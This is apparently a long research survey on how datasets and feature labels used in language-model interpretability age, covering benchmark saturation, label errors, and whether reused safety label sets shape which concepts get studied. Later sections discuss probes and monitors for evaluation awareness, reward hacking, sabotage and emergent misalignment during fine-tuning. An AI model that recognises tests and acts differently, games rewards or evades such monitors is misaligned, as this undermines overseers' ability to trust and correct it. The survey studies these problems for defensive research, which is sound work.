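Three of AxBench's four lists come from layers in this table, all but the one from layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. But new labels on the website don't change the copies in a published dataset, and AxBench's lists appear to have stayed the same. In September 2026, Jafari and colleagues still described Concept500 as a random sample from the released Gemma Scope inventory. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* kept the same concepts in the following two months.

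Relabelling 500 features would cost about 10 cents at Paulo and colleagues' price, so comparability with earlier results is again a more likely reason than cost for reusing the old labels.

The old labels matter most when comparing a new method with the original SAE features, because the comparison would still test those features against labels that Neuronpedia may have replaced. A researcher who looks up a feature on Neuronpedia today could find a description that doesn't match the dataset's texts, and might wrongly conclude that the feature has changed.

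Records of the changes are limited. Feature pages name the method and model used to produce each label, and sometimes keep old labels beside new ones. For one feature of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists a label from GPT-3.5 Turbo about words related to "Serbian" and one from GPT-4o-mini about "Ser" followed by a number. But according to Karne, the interface for downloading labels provides no version number, snapshot or date for each one, and the labels can change at any time. Karne therefore published copies of the labels downloaded on 24 and 25 May 2026, so others could repeat the study with the same wording.

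Labels for newer models aren't necessarily better. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope 2 labels for the four most important features in its experiments. Three had no recorded activations to check a label against, and one of those three had no label either. The fourth had both, but its strongest activations were mostly on spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in words like "Let's", which didn't clearly fit its label.

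*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) writes its own labels from the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and uses Neuronpedia's labels only as a cross-check. This avoids relying on an outdated label, but labels written this way can still be wrong for weaker activations. A dataset would be easier to audit if it recorded each feature's dictionary and index, the label's date, the model that wrote the label, and some texts that activate the feature weakly. Later users could then test the label on the original model before deciding that a newer model had made it outdated.

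## How long language datasets stay useful

Labelled texts should stay useful for longer than feature labels, but how long depends on what people use them for. A dataset that is useless for comparing the newest models can still be good for training a probe.

### Three half-lives for one cohort

One way to put a number on this is a half-life. Take a cohort of datasets, such as all those released in one year, and choose a test that each dataset either passes or fails. If $S(t)$ is the share that still pass at age $t$, the half-life is the earliest age by which at least half have failed:

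$$t_{1/2} = \min\{t : S(t) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

How long a dataset stays useful can vary a lot with the test. The table gives the age, in years, at which each of eight invented datasets fails. A dash means the dataset still passed after ten years.

| Dataset (invented) | Researchers stop using it | It stops separating good models from better ones | More than 5% of its labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
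| A | 1 | 4 | – |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 6 | – |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 6 | 2 | – |
| F | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| G | – | 3 | 0 |
| H | – | 5 | – |
| **Half-life** | **2** | **3** | **7** |

Researchers still use dataset G ten years after its release, although it had too many wrong labels from the start and stopped distinguishing the best models from one another after three years.

The label column mixes two problems. B, D and G had bad labels from the start, so age did not cause their failure. F's labels were right at first but became wrong when the facts changed, as would happen to a set of true and false statements about who holds which public office. If F's labels had stayed right, only three of the eight datasets would have failed, and we could conclude only that the half-life exceeds ten years.

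No published study appears to estimate a half-life in this sense for language datasets. The closest is probably *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), in which Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues traced 3,765 benchmarks (datasets with scoring rules for comparing models) through Papers With Code, a public catalogue of results. They called a benchmark "disbanded" from the year its results stopped appearing for good. Very few were disbanded before 2020 and many more in 2020 and 2021, though part of that rise comes from the records ending soon afterwards.

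Ott and colleagues' map of benchmark lifetimes leaves out benchmarks with fewer than three results, which are the most likely to have been abandoned early. Only 661 of 1,318 language benchmarks had results from three or more dates. If the rest were counted, the half-life of benchmark use could be very short. But Ott and colleagues also estimate that the catalogue contained only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned were probably still in use.

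Other published figures are easy to mistake for half-lives. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that the average dataset was about five years old when a paper used it. That average leaves out datasets that researchers had stopped using, so it doesn't show how long datasets typically stay useful. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker suggests that carefully built benchmarks such as FrontierMath approach saturation within one or two years, but this is an impression from a conversation, not a measurement.

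### Concentration on fewer datasets, 2015 to 2020

Datasets compete for use, so a few can last for many years while most disappear quickly. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how uneven this competition was in 133 research areas, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If $x_i$ is the number of times papers in an area used dataset $i$, and there are $n$ datasets with average use $\bar{x}$, then

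$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}, \qquad G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\,G.$$

The second formula corrects for small numbers of datasets. A score of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one. An area with four datasets, used 25, 8, 5 and 2 times, would score 0.60, which was the median across areas in 2020.

After adjusting for the size and age of each area, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In language research, concentration either rose less than in other fields or fell slightly, depending on the statistical model. This difference from other fields was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added smaller areas.

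Language researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks less often. In the median language area, 27.4% of dataset uses involved a dataset made for another task, compared with a median of 57.8% across all areas. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to make, or that larger communities may be more inclined to build their own.

These figures describe past practice because they end in 2020, before chat models changed how people test language systems. They are also a poor measure of a dataset's quality, because researchers may reuse a dataset mainly to keep their results comparable, as they do with AxBench's concepts.

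### When a benchmark stops ranking models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still score higher.

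They turned this into an index based on the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, written as fractions:

$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test questions, and SE is the expected noise in the difference between the two scores. The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

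The noise formula uses the square root of $n$ where ordinary statistics would use $n$ itself, and this has a large effect. Akhtar and colleagues made the change because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%, their formula treats the benchmark as having only 100 questions. This gives an SE of about 0.040 and an index of 0.78, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the SE would be about 0.004, the gap between the two scores would be five times the SE, and the index would be practically zero.

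Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters. Using $n$ left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of what share are saturated. It also found that larger test sets were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the formula is defined.

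The index doesn't test for a ceiling either, since it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all scored about 40% would count as saturated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when leading models score above 90%, which would exclude that case. Anyone reporting a half-life for saturation would have to state which definition they used.

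Age had a modest effect. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend was not statistically significant by itself, although age was one of the most consistent predictors in an analysis that combined several properties. These percentages don't give a half-life, because the 60 benchmarks aren't a cohort. Many came from developers' reports and had to appear in at least five, and all needed fairly current leaderboards, so the sample would miss benchmarks that saturated quickly and that everyone then dropped.

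Many developers keep test questions secret to make a benchmark last. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* reports in its conference abstract that hiding test data had no protective effect. However, the study compares 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Expert-built benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This finding is more useful to anyone building a dataset, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the two groups are hard to compare.

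A benchmark can also lose one use while keeping another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a set of 1,696 questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They chose the questions so that a fixed group of models would score around the passing mark, between 46.9% and 74.6%, and froze that group on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored within the intended range, and the best scored 91.6%.

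Huang and colleagues estimate that the score range lasted about six weeks. They call this the benchmark's half-life, though the figure describes a single dataset rather than a cohort. The questions still separated the models very well, with scores differing by up to 66 percentage points among models that reliably used the required answer format.

### Names from 1996, tested on news from 2020

CoNLL-2003 is the clearest example of an old language dataset that has stayed useful. It is a collection of Reuters news articles in which annotators marked the names of people, organizations, places and other things. Researchers had used it for almost 20 years to train and test software that finds names. The test articles date from December 1996, so there was good reason to suspect that systems trained on the dataset would struggle with modern news.

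Liu and Ritter (2023), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, made a new test set from Reuters articles published in December 2020 and labelled it in the original CoNLL-2003 style. To check their labelling, they relabelled some of the old articles and got an F1 score of 95.5 against the original labels. F1 combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names found. Liu and Ritter then trained more than 20 models on the old training articles and compared the models' F1 scores on the old and new test sets.

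| Model | Latest text used in pretraining | Change in F1, 1996 test to 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | −20.3% |
| ELMo with BiLSTM-CRF | 2011 | −5.7% |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | −2.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | +0.6% |
| T5-3B | 2019 | +0.7% |
| LUKE-Large | 2019 | +1.1% |

The older designs at the top of the table did worse on modern news, but several pretrained transformers, the design behind today's language models, did slightly better despite learning from equally old labels. They had apparently learned enough about modern language in pretraining that they only needed the 1996 articles to learn what counts as a name.

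The drop in the weaker models could have had two causes. Language and names change over time, which Liu and Ritter call temporal drift. Researchers had also spent two decades choosing designs that did well on the same test articles, and some might have suited those articles without being better in general.

Liu and Ritter tested for this kind of overfitting by plotting each model's score on the new test against its score on the old one and fitting a line. If much of the progress had been overfitting, gains on the old test should have brought smaller gains on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 2.7 extra points on the new one. This isn't conclusive, because most of the models that did best on the old test had also been trained on more recent text, which would help them on the new test and could hide some overfitting.

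Liu and Ritter's other check avoids that problem by using only articles from the 1990s. They reshuffled the original collection into new training and test sets, so the models were tested on different articles from the same source. Of the 17 models, 15 did better than before and two did slightly worse. Models that had overfitted to the old test articles should have done worse. They made only one split, which may have happened to be easy, but together the two checks are fairly good evidence against overfitting.

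The evidence for temporal drift comes from changing the pretraining text. When researchers retrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of 2007 to 2011, its performance drop shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. They also gave RoBERTa-Base extra pretraining on news from a single year, and repeated this for every year from 2007 to 2019. Later years tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.55.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run old labelled texts through a new model, because the new model supplies the up-to-date knowledge of language. But training a name-finder usually adjusts the whole model, while a probe uses the activations as they are. Names are also an unusually stable concept, since what counted as a person's name in 1996 still does, whereas what counts as a dangerous request has changed.

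### Wrong labels, leaked tests and withdrawn data

Like automatic feature labels, labels in human-checked datasets can be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the items it examined from two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting the errors raised leading models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. By contrast, Huang and colleagues compared 31,312 groups of repeated questions from Taiwan's national examinations and found that the official answers agreed in 99.91% of them. Matching answers could still be wrong, since an examiner could repeat the same mistake.

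Huang and colleagues had also removed questions that depended on a missing picture, but a second reading of the collection found another 2,180. A correct answer key doesn't help if the text lacks the information needed to answer the question.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found wrong labels on 10.5% of a collection of scanned documents, but on 31% of those labelled as letters, mostly because letters are hard to tell from memos. Datasets built from older ones can inherit these errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that error rates in datasets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet itself.

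Even if the labels never change, their errors matter more as models improve. If the answer key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a model that is truly right 80% of the time will disagree with the key on about 218 questions, and the key will be wrong on 24 of those (11%). A model that is right 98% of the time will disagree on about 49, and the key will be wrong on 29 of those (60%). *Stands to Reason* (2025) describes this pattern in datasets of idioms, where people judged many of the larger models' supposed mistakes to be valid answers.

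Test questions can also leak into training data. Huang and colleagues checked TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, and found that 136 of its 20,160 test questions, less than 1%, also appeared word for word in the parts meant for training, tuning or worked examples. Such duplicates are easy to remove once found. Leakage into pretraining is harder to check because outsiders rarely have the full training text of a commercial model. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, but they grouped leakage with label errors and other faults, so their figures don't show how much harm leakage causes.

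A dataset can stay in use after it is withdrawn. The best evidence comes from image datasets. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study that found published papers had used three withdrawn collections, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that people could still download MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs, from a file-sharing site, and that others had made new datasets from it. Use may eventually fade. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count, though the two counts may have used different search methods.

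Text collections can also retain findings that have since been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted, and estimates that peS2o contains about a third of them. For 79% of those in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A researcher who used statements from such a collection as true examples to train a truthfulness probe would label some discredited findings as true.

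Some datasets disappear while people still want them. Twitter's rules once barred researchers from publishing large collections of tweets, so they shared identification numbers that others could use to download the tweets again. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, tried to download 30 collections up to four years old this way and recovered 81.4% of the tweets. Older collections had lost more of their tweets, though the surviving text was largely representative of the originals.

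*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that in collections on controversial subjects, the surviving tweets leaned towards one political side. A dataset of online abuse shared in this way might lose mainly its abusive examples, because those are the posts a platform is most likely to delete.

### What matters for a probe

A benchmark can no longer rank the best models once they all score near the maximum. A dataset for training probes can still be useful at that point, because it needs texts with and without the concept, even if every new model can tell them apart. If anything, a probe is more likely to find the distinction in the activations of a model that handles it easily.

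Saturation is a problem in two cases. The first is comparing probes. If every method reaches an AUC of 0.99 on a sentiment dataset, the dataset can't show which method is best. The second is building probes for a model's own mistakes, because they need examples of mistakes. A model that gets 98% of 1,000 questions right provides only 20 examples.

Wrong labels can harm probes as well as rankings, but how much depends on the kind of error. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations for texts with and without the concept, and suppose that a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each group is wrong. The difference in means computed from these labels is

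$$[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-] - [(1-\varepsilon)\mu_- + \varepsilon\mu_+] = (1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

With 10% of labels wrong, the direction vector is a fifth shorter but points the same way, so random errors do little harm to training if there are enough texts. The same errors in test labels do more harm because they lower a good probe's measured score. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test labels are wrong and a probe's true AUC is $A$, its measured AUC is $(1-2\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon$. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect probe would score 0.90.

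Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones because they change the direction the probe learns. If annotators label most memos as letters, the probe will learn to treat memos as letters even when the model is better, and a test set with the same errors will count those mistakes as correct.

Changes in a word's meaning produce such errors. Texts about "jailbreaks" from 2015 would mostly concern prisons and phones, so a probe trained on them would be poor at detecting prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Labels on factual statements can also go out of date. If a newer model has learned that an office has a new holder, an old dataset will label the model's correct knowledge as false. Rereading a sample of the texts would catch many of these cases and take much less work than building a new dataset.

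A new model may have been trained on a public dataset, perhaps with its labels, and the effect of this is hard to judge. The model's activations might reflect memorization of those texts, and a probe could do well on them but fail on new ones. The risk is greatest when the two groups of texts come from different places. If the harmful prompts come from a famous benchmark and the harmless ones from ordinary conversations, a probe can separate them by detecting which texts the model saw in training.

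Liu and Ritter's experiment provides some evidence on exposure, because none of their models could have read the December 2020 articles before the test. The best models did as well on these as on the 1996 articles, so memory of the old articles can't have helped them much. But the experiment tested models trained to find names, the largest with 3 billion parameters, not probes on frozen activations.

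The main tests of probes after updates, by Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim, compare versions of a model on the same texts. That design is right for detecting drift, but it can't separate drift from exposure to the texts in training. Tsatsos found that safe and unsafe prompts were easier to tell apart in the successors than in the base models, possibly because the successors' later training included similar prompts, or even the same ones.

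A direct test would need fresh texts for the same concepts and an older model trained before the public dataset appeared. Suppose probes on the older model score 0.90 on the public texts and 0.88 on the fresh ones, while probes on the newer model score 0.97 and 0.90. The older model's gap of 0.02 can't come from exposure to the public texts, so the fresh texts must be slightly harder. Subtracting that 0.02 from the newer model's gap of 0.07 leaves 0.05 as a rough estimate of how much exposure inflated its score.

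## Whether existing label sets decide which safety concepts are studied

A dataset can be correctly labelled and good for training probes but contain nothing about the problem a new model has. If researchers mostly reuse existing datasets, they may study harm and refusal because labelled data for them is easy to get, and neglect concerns that nobody has labelled.

The worry is that researchers reuse the same few safety datasets, and that concepts missing from those datasets go unstudied as a result. There is some evidence of reuse, and it's easy to find concepts that a particular dataset omits. The evidence on whether these omissions hold back research is indirect and mixed.

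### The same datasets in different papers

The table lists the main safety data in six papers from 2026. Five train or transfer probes. The sixth, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), models how people and language models decide whether a text is unsafe.

| Paper | Safety data | Target concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | LLM-LAT, HarmfulQA, AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, BeaverTails, TruthfulQA | Refusal, correct answers |
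| Bakker and Louizos | BeaverTails, Toxic-chat, TruthfulQA | Unsafe responses, correct answers |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | BeaverTails, Liars' Bench | Harmfulness, dishonesty |
| Duan | WildGuardMix, XSTest, a set of texts with personal information, Duan's own templates | Harmfulness, refusal, privacy, high stakes |
| Tsatsos | XSTest, OR-Bench | Harmful requests |
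| Oesterling and colleagues | BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, DICES | What annotators judge unsafe |

BeaverTails, a 2023 collection of prompts and model responses with safety labels, appears in four of the six papers. XSTest and WildGuardMix each appear in two. All six papers study harm, unsafe content or refusal, and three also study honesty or whether answers are true. Only Duan's privacy and high-stakes probes cover other subjects.

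This is a convenience sample, and a rather uniform one, since most of the papers examine whether a probe still works on another model. Researchers studying that have good reason to choose familiar data. Two more papers from 2026 address other questions, and neither takes its main data from BeaverTails, which brings the count to four of eight. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) study whether models can tell a test from real use. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to detect emergent misalignment as it develops.

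The four papers also use BeaverTails for different purposes, and mostly share its range of subjects rather than its labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* trains probes on its labels, using 750 harmful and 750 benign responses. Bakker and Louizos used only its prompts, with new responses and labels. Armstrong and colleagues used 256 of its harmful prompts to fit one set of maps, but not to build the refusal direction. Oesterling and colleagues extracted a list of concepts from it.

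Counting datasets by name can also understate reuse, because collections overlap. Armstrong and colleagues drew 448 harmful instructions for their refusal experiments from five collections. Their counts for each collection add up to 474 because some prompts appear in more than one collection.

*SafetyPrompts* (2024), the broadest count, reviewed 144 open datasets for language model safety and found that developers' release papers and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction of them. But it describes the choices as highly idiosyncratic, which suggests that developers weren't all picking the same few datasets. The review looked at how people test what models write, so its findings may not hold for probes.

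Reused labels can cover a wide range of concepts when the original collection is broad. The 24 tasks that *GateWatch* (2026) takes from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection of 113 were chosen to cover different kinds of concept, from word forms to ethics and abuse.

### 483 concepts from one dataset

Oesterling and colleagues' concept list shows how a vocabulary is limited by its source. They asked GPT-4o to list every word or phrase in each BeaverTails text that was relevant to the text's safety. They then removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest, and had GPT-4o name each group. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts.

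Many of the labels are unsurprising, such as "weaponry", "drug acquisition" and "sexual exploitation". Others, such as "pet care", "music genre" and "meat-based meals", are presumably there because a text about something harmful also mentioned them. None of the labels covers evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize a test), reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) or sabotage.

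| Concern about a model | Closest entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | "evaluation", "inspection and testing", "self-awareness" | Whether the model recognizes that someone is testing it |
| Reward hacking | "dishonesty", "manipulation" | A score that the model raises without doing the task |
| Sabotage | "disruption", "destructive actions" | Whether the model is undermining its own assigned work |

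This procedure probably could not have found the missing concerns. BeaverTails consists of prompts paired with responses, but reward hacking requires a scored task, and sabotage requires work that the model can undermine. A model may also be aware that it is being evaluated without ever writing so. In addition, the instructions limited GPT-4o to words and phrases present in the text.

None of this is a fault in the study, which needed a list for modelling annotators' decisions. Oesterling and colleagues deliberately limited the list to what a text contains and left out how to interpret the text. Using the list as an inventory of safety concepts to look for in a new model would be a problem.

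They also showed that researchers can easily extend a list. For DICES, a dataset with safety ratings from people, they made a second list of 54 concepts. It starts from the harm categories of three datasets and adds entries for what the model does, such as "model: feigning ignorance" and "model: changing the subject". These entries are closer to concerns about a model's own conduct, but the list still lacks evaluation awareness, reward hacking and sabotage.

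An incomplete list can also distort the concepts that are on it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that score a fixed list of concepts and then decide from those scores. If the decision depends on something missing from the list, training can push that information into the scores for other concepts. In the paper's example, a system recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the grade score may come to carry information about that. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

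Oesterling and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Their concept labels are yes or no and come from a fixed text-matching step that doesn't use the annotators' decisions.

### Evaluation awareness as a test case

Evaluation awareness is missing from the BeaverTails list, but researchers have studied it. Labelled data appeared in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which includes questions about whether the model is in testing or deployment. In 2025, Needham and colleagues published a study using transcripts labelled as tests or real use, and Nguyen and colleagues used probes and steering to look for the concept inside models. In 2026, Devbunova made a dataset designed to separate evaluations from their usual format.

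The probing work by Nguyen and colleagues appeared roughly a year after SAD, which would fit the idea that the availability of datasets determines what people study. But growing concern about models that recognize tests could have led to both the datasets and the probes, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a single concept.

A label set may also fail to capture the concept people want to study. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to sort the Needham transcripts into tests and real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used Devbunova's prompts, in which tests and real requests each come in both a benchmark format and a casual one. The best model reached 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, apparently because it had been recognizing the format.

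Models' scores on the transcripts did not correlate significantly with their scores on Devbunova's prompts. If one team used the transcripts and another used the prompts, both would say they study evaluation awareness, but they could be studying different things. A popular dataset may therefore influence what researchers mean by a concept as well as how many of them study it.

Nayan and colleagues also looked for the concept in an SAE dictionary for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. A probe detected the concept moderately well, with a best-layer AUC of 0.680 on SAD and 0.745 on Devbunova's prompts. But no single SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and the closest was about 79 degrees away (cosine similarity 0.198).

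The features whose activity differed most between tests and real use mostly responded to formatting. The one exception with a clear meaning was associated with words for "statement" in several languages. It isn't a feature for evaluation in general, because its average activation was 12.3 on tests in benchmark format but 0.04 on tests in casual format, lower than the 1.0 to 1.7 on real requests.

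Someone searching this dictionary for a feature meaning "this is a test" would probably not have found one, while labelled prompts were enough to build a usable probe. This is a good reason to make label sets, but only weak evidence against searching without them. Nayan and colleagues call the SAE analysis exploratory, and it covers one small model. The probe for that model was only moderately accurate, so there may have been no clean direction for a feature to match, or several features together might represent the concept. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders did find signs of test awareness in Claude models.

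### Seven chosen traits against 256 learned features

Nghiem and colleagues compared concepts that people chose with features that a network learned. They wanted to catch emergent misalignment during fine-tuning without repeatedly testing the model's behaviour. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The difference in means between the two sets, scaled to length 1, gave the trait's direction $d_t$.

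Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$, and $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint. A regression model trained on runs with four fine-tuning datasets used these numbers to predict what share of the fine-tuned model's answers would be misaligned. It flagged any checkpoint where the predicted share was above 6%.

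The main test used three other datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their measured answers were misaligned. For comparison, Nghiem and colleagues trained an SAE with 256 features on each original model and used the changes in those features as the regression's input. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations varied most, without using any named concepts.

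| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven chosen traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven directions from PCA | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| 256 SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The monitor that used the chosen traits missed 4 dangerous checkpoints, while the one that used SAE features missed 69. The choice of traits also mattered, and the same kind of monitor missed 36.9% when it used seven concepts unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality.

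The SAE was a weak baseline, though. It had only 256 features, while public dictionaries often have at least 16,000, and a regression with 256 inputs can easily overfit on only 12 fine-tuning runs per model. PCA is a fairer comparison because it uses seven numbers, as the chosen traits do, and its AUC was much closer to theirs. The experiment doesn't show how well a large dictionary would do.

The chosen traits, honesty and harmlessness, are also close to what the misalignment test measures, so the task was to detect a known concern, which labels usually do better than SAEs. The result provides little evidence about problems that nobody expects.

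Still, the monitor detected "emergent misalignment", which isn't one of the seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the traits as a joint set of coordinates, not as clean measures of seven separate behaviours. A score along a direction named "honesty" can carry information about other things, like the tumour grade in Parisini and colleagues' example, but here the extra information is helpful. Probes built from an incomplete list may therefore still detect a concept missing from it.

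Even with a good list of traits, the monitor depended heavily on labelled examples of dangerous fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger pool of training runs and left out parts of that pool. Without three datasets of harmful advice, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they removed a dataset about extreme sports, the main remaining source of dangerous examples, it missed 68%.

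### Whether gaps hold research back

None of these studies tests whether gaps in datasets cause researchers to neglect safety concepts, but in some of them, researchers who lacked labelled data made their own. Nghiem and colleagues wrote prompts for seven traits, and Duan wrote templates for high-stakes situations. Tsatsos describes work by Bergen and colleagues, who trained reward-hacking probes on synthetic examples and found that the probes also worked in new test environments. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites other studies that use activations to detect reward hacking, and some that look for malicious behaviour in groups of agents.

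Researchers can evidently study a concept without a public dataset for it, but concepts with datasets could still get more attention than their importance justifies. Published papers are a poor way to find neglected concepts, because a concept that everybody ignored has no papers. Published papers also can't show what companies do with private label sets.

Checking examples takes more work than writing them. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes four new concept datasets. A language model wrote the texts and language models relabelled them, but the researchers still labelled between 360 and 600 examples per concept by hand to validate the labels. They leave full automation to later work. Someone determined to study a concept would still label a few hundred examples, but someone choosing between two equally interesting concepts could easily pick the one that already has labels.

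Reusing datasets also has benefits. Duan and Tsatsos both tested probes on XSTest prompts after model updates, which makes their results easier to compare. *GateWatch* could compare its method with classifiers released alongside the 113 tasks. *GAVEL* (2026) proposes small reusable datasets for individual concepts as a shared vocabulary for monitoring. A team could then write a new safety rule by combining existing concepts, without building a dataset for each domain.

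More datasets are also becoming available. Liars' Bench appeared in 2025, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used its honest and dishonest examples the following year. This quick adoption is encouraging, but honesty was already a popular subject, so it doesn't show that a new dataset can lead researchers to study a neglected one.

### A test of the causal claim

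A staggered release of datasets could settle the question. Researchers would choose 40 safety concerns that have no public label set, drawing them from incident reports and developers' risk assessments so that existing datasets don't determine the list. They would build label sets of similar size and quality for all 40, publish a random 20, and hold back the rest for 18 months. They would then count the interpretability papers on each concern, including papers whose authors made their own data. Because the published sets are chosen at random, earlier interest in a concern couldn't explain a consistent difference between the published and withheld groups.

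Suppose that concerns with a published dataset attract five papers on average and the others two, with a standard deviation of four in each group. The standard error of the difference would be

$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 1.26,$$

so a difference of three papers would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. Some of the extra papers might come from researchers who would otherwise have studied a concern in the other group. The difference would then overstate how much new research the datasets produced, but it would still show that datasets influence what people study.

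Holding back safety data has a downside, so a team might prefer to study past releases. It could check whether the number of interpretability papers on a concern rose after the first dataset for that concern appeared, and compare this with the change in papers that study only behaviour. This method avoids that downside but is less convincing, because people may release datasets just when they expect interest to grow.

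A smaller experiment could test whether an incomplete list makes auditors overlook the problems it leaves out. The organizers would train an open model to have two hidden problems. Some teams would get a probe for one of the problems, chosen at random, and others would get no probes. Suppose teams without probes find each problem 30% of the time, while teams with a probe find the covered problem 60% of the time and the other one 15%. The probe would have helped with one problem and distracted teams from the other. If teams with a probe still found the uncovered problem 30% of the time, the incomplete list would have done no harm, and the case against reusing old lists would be much weaker.
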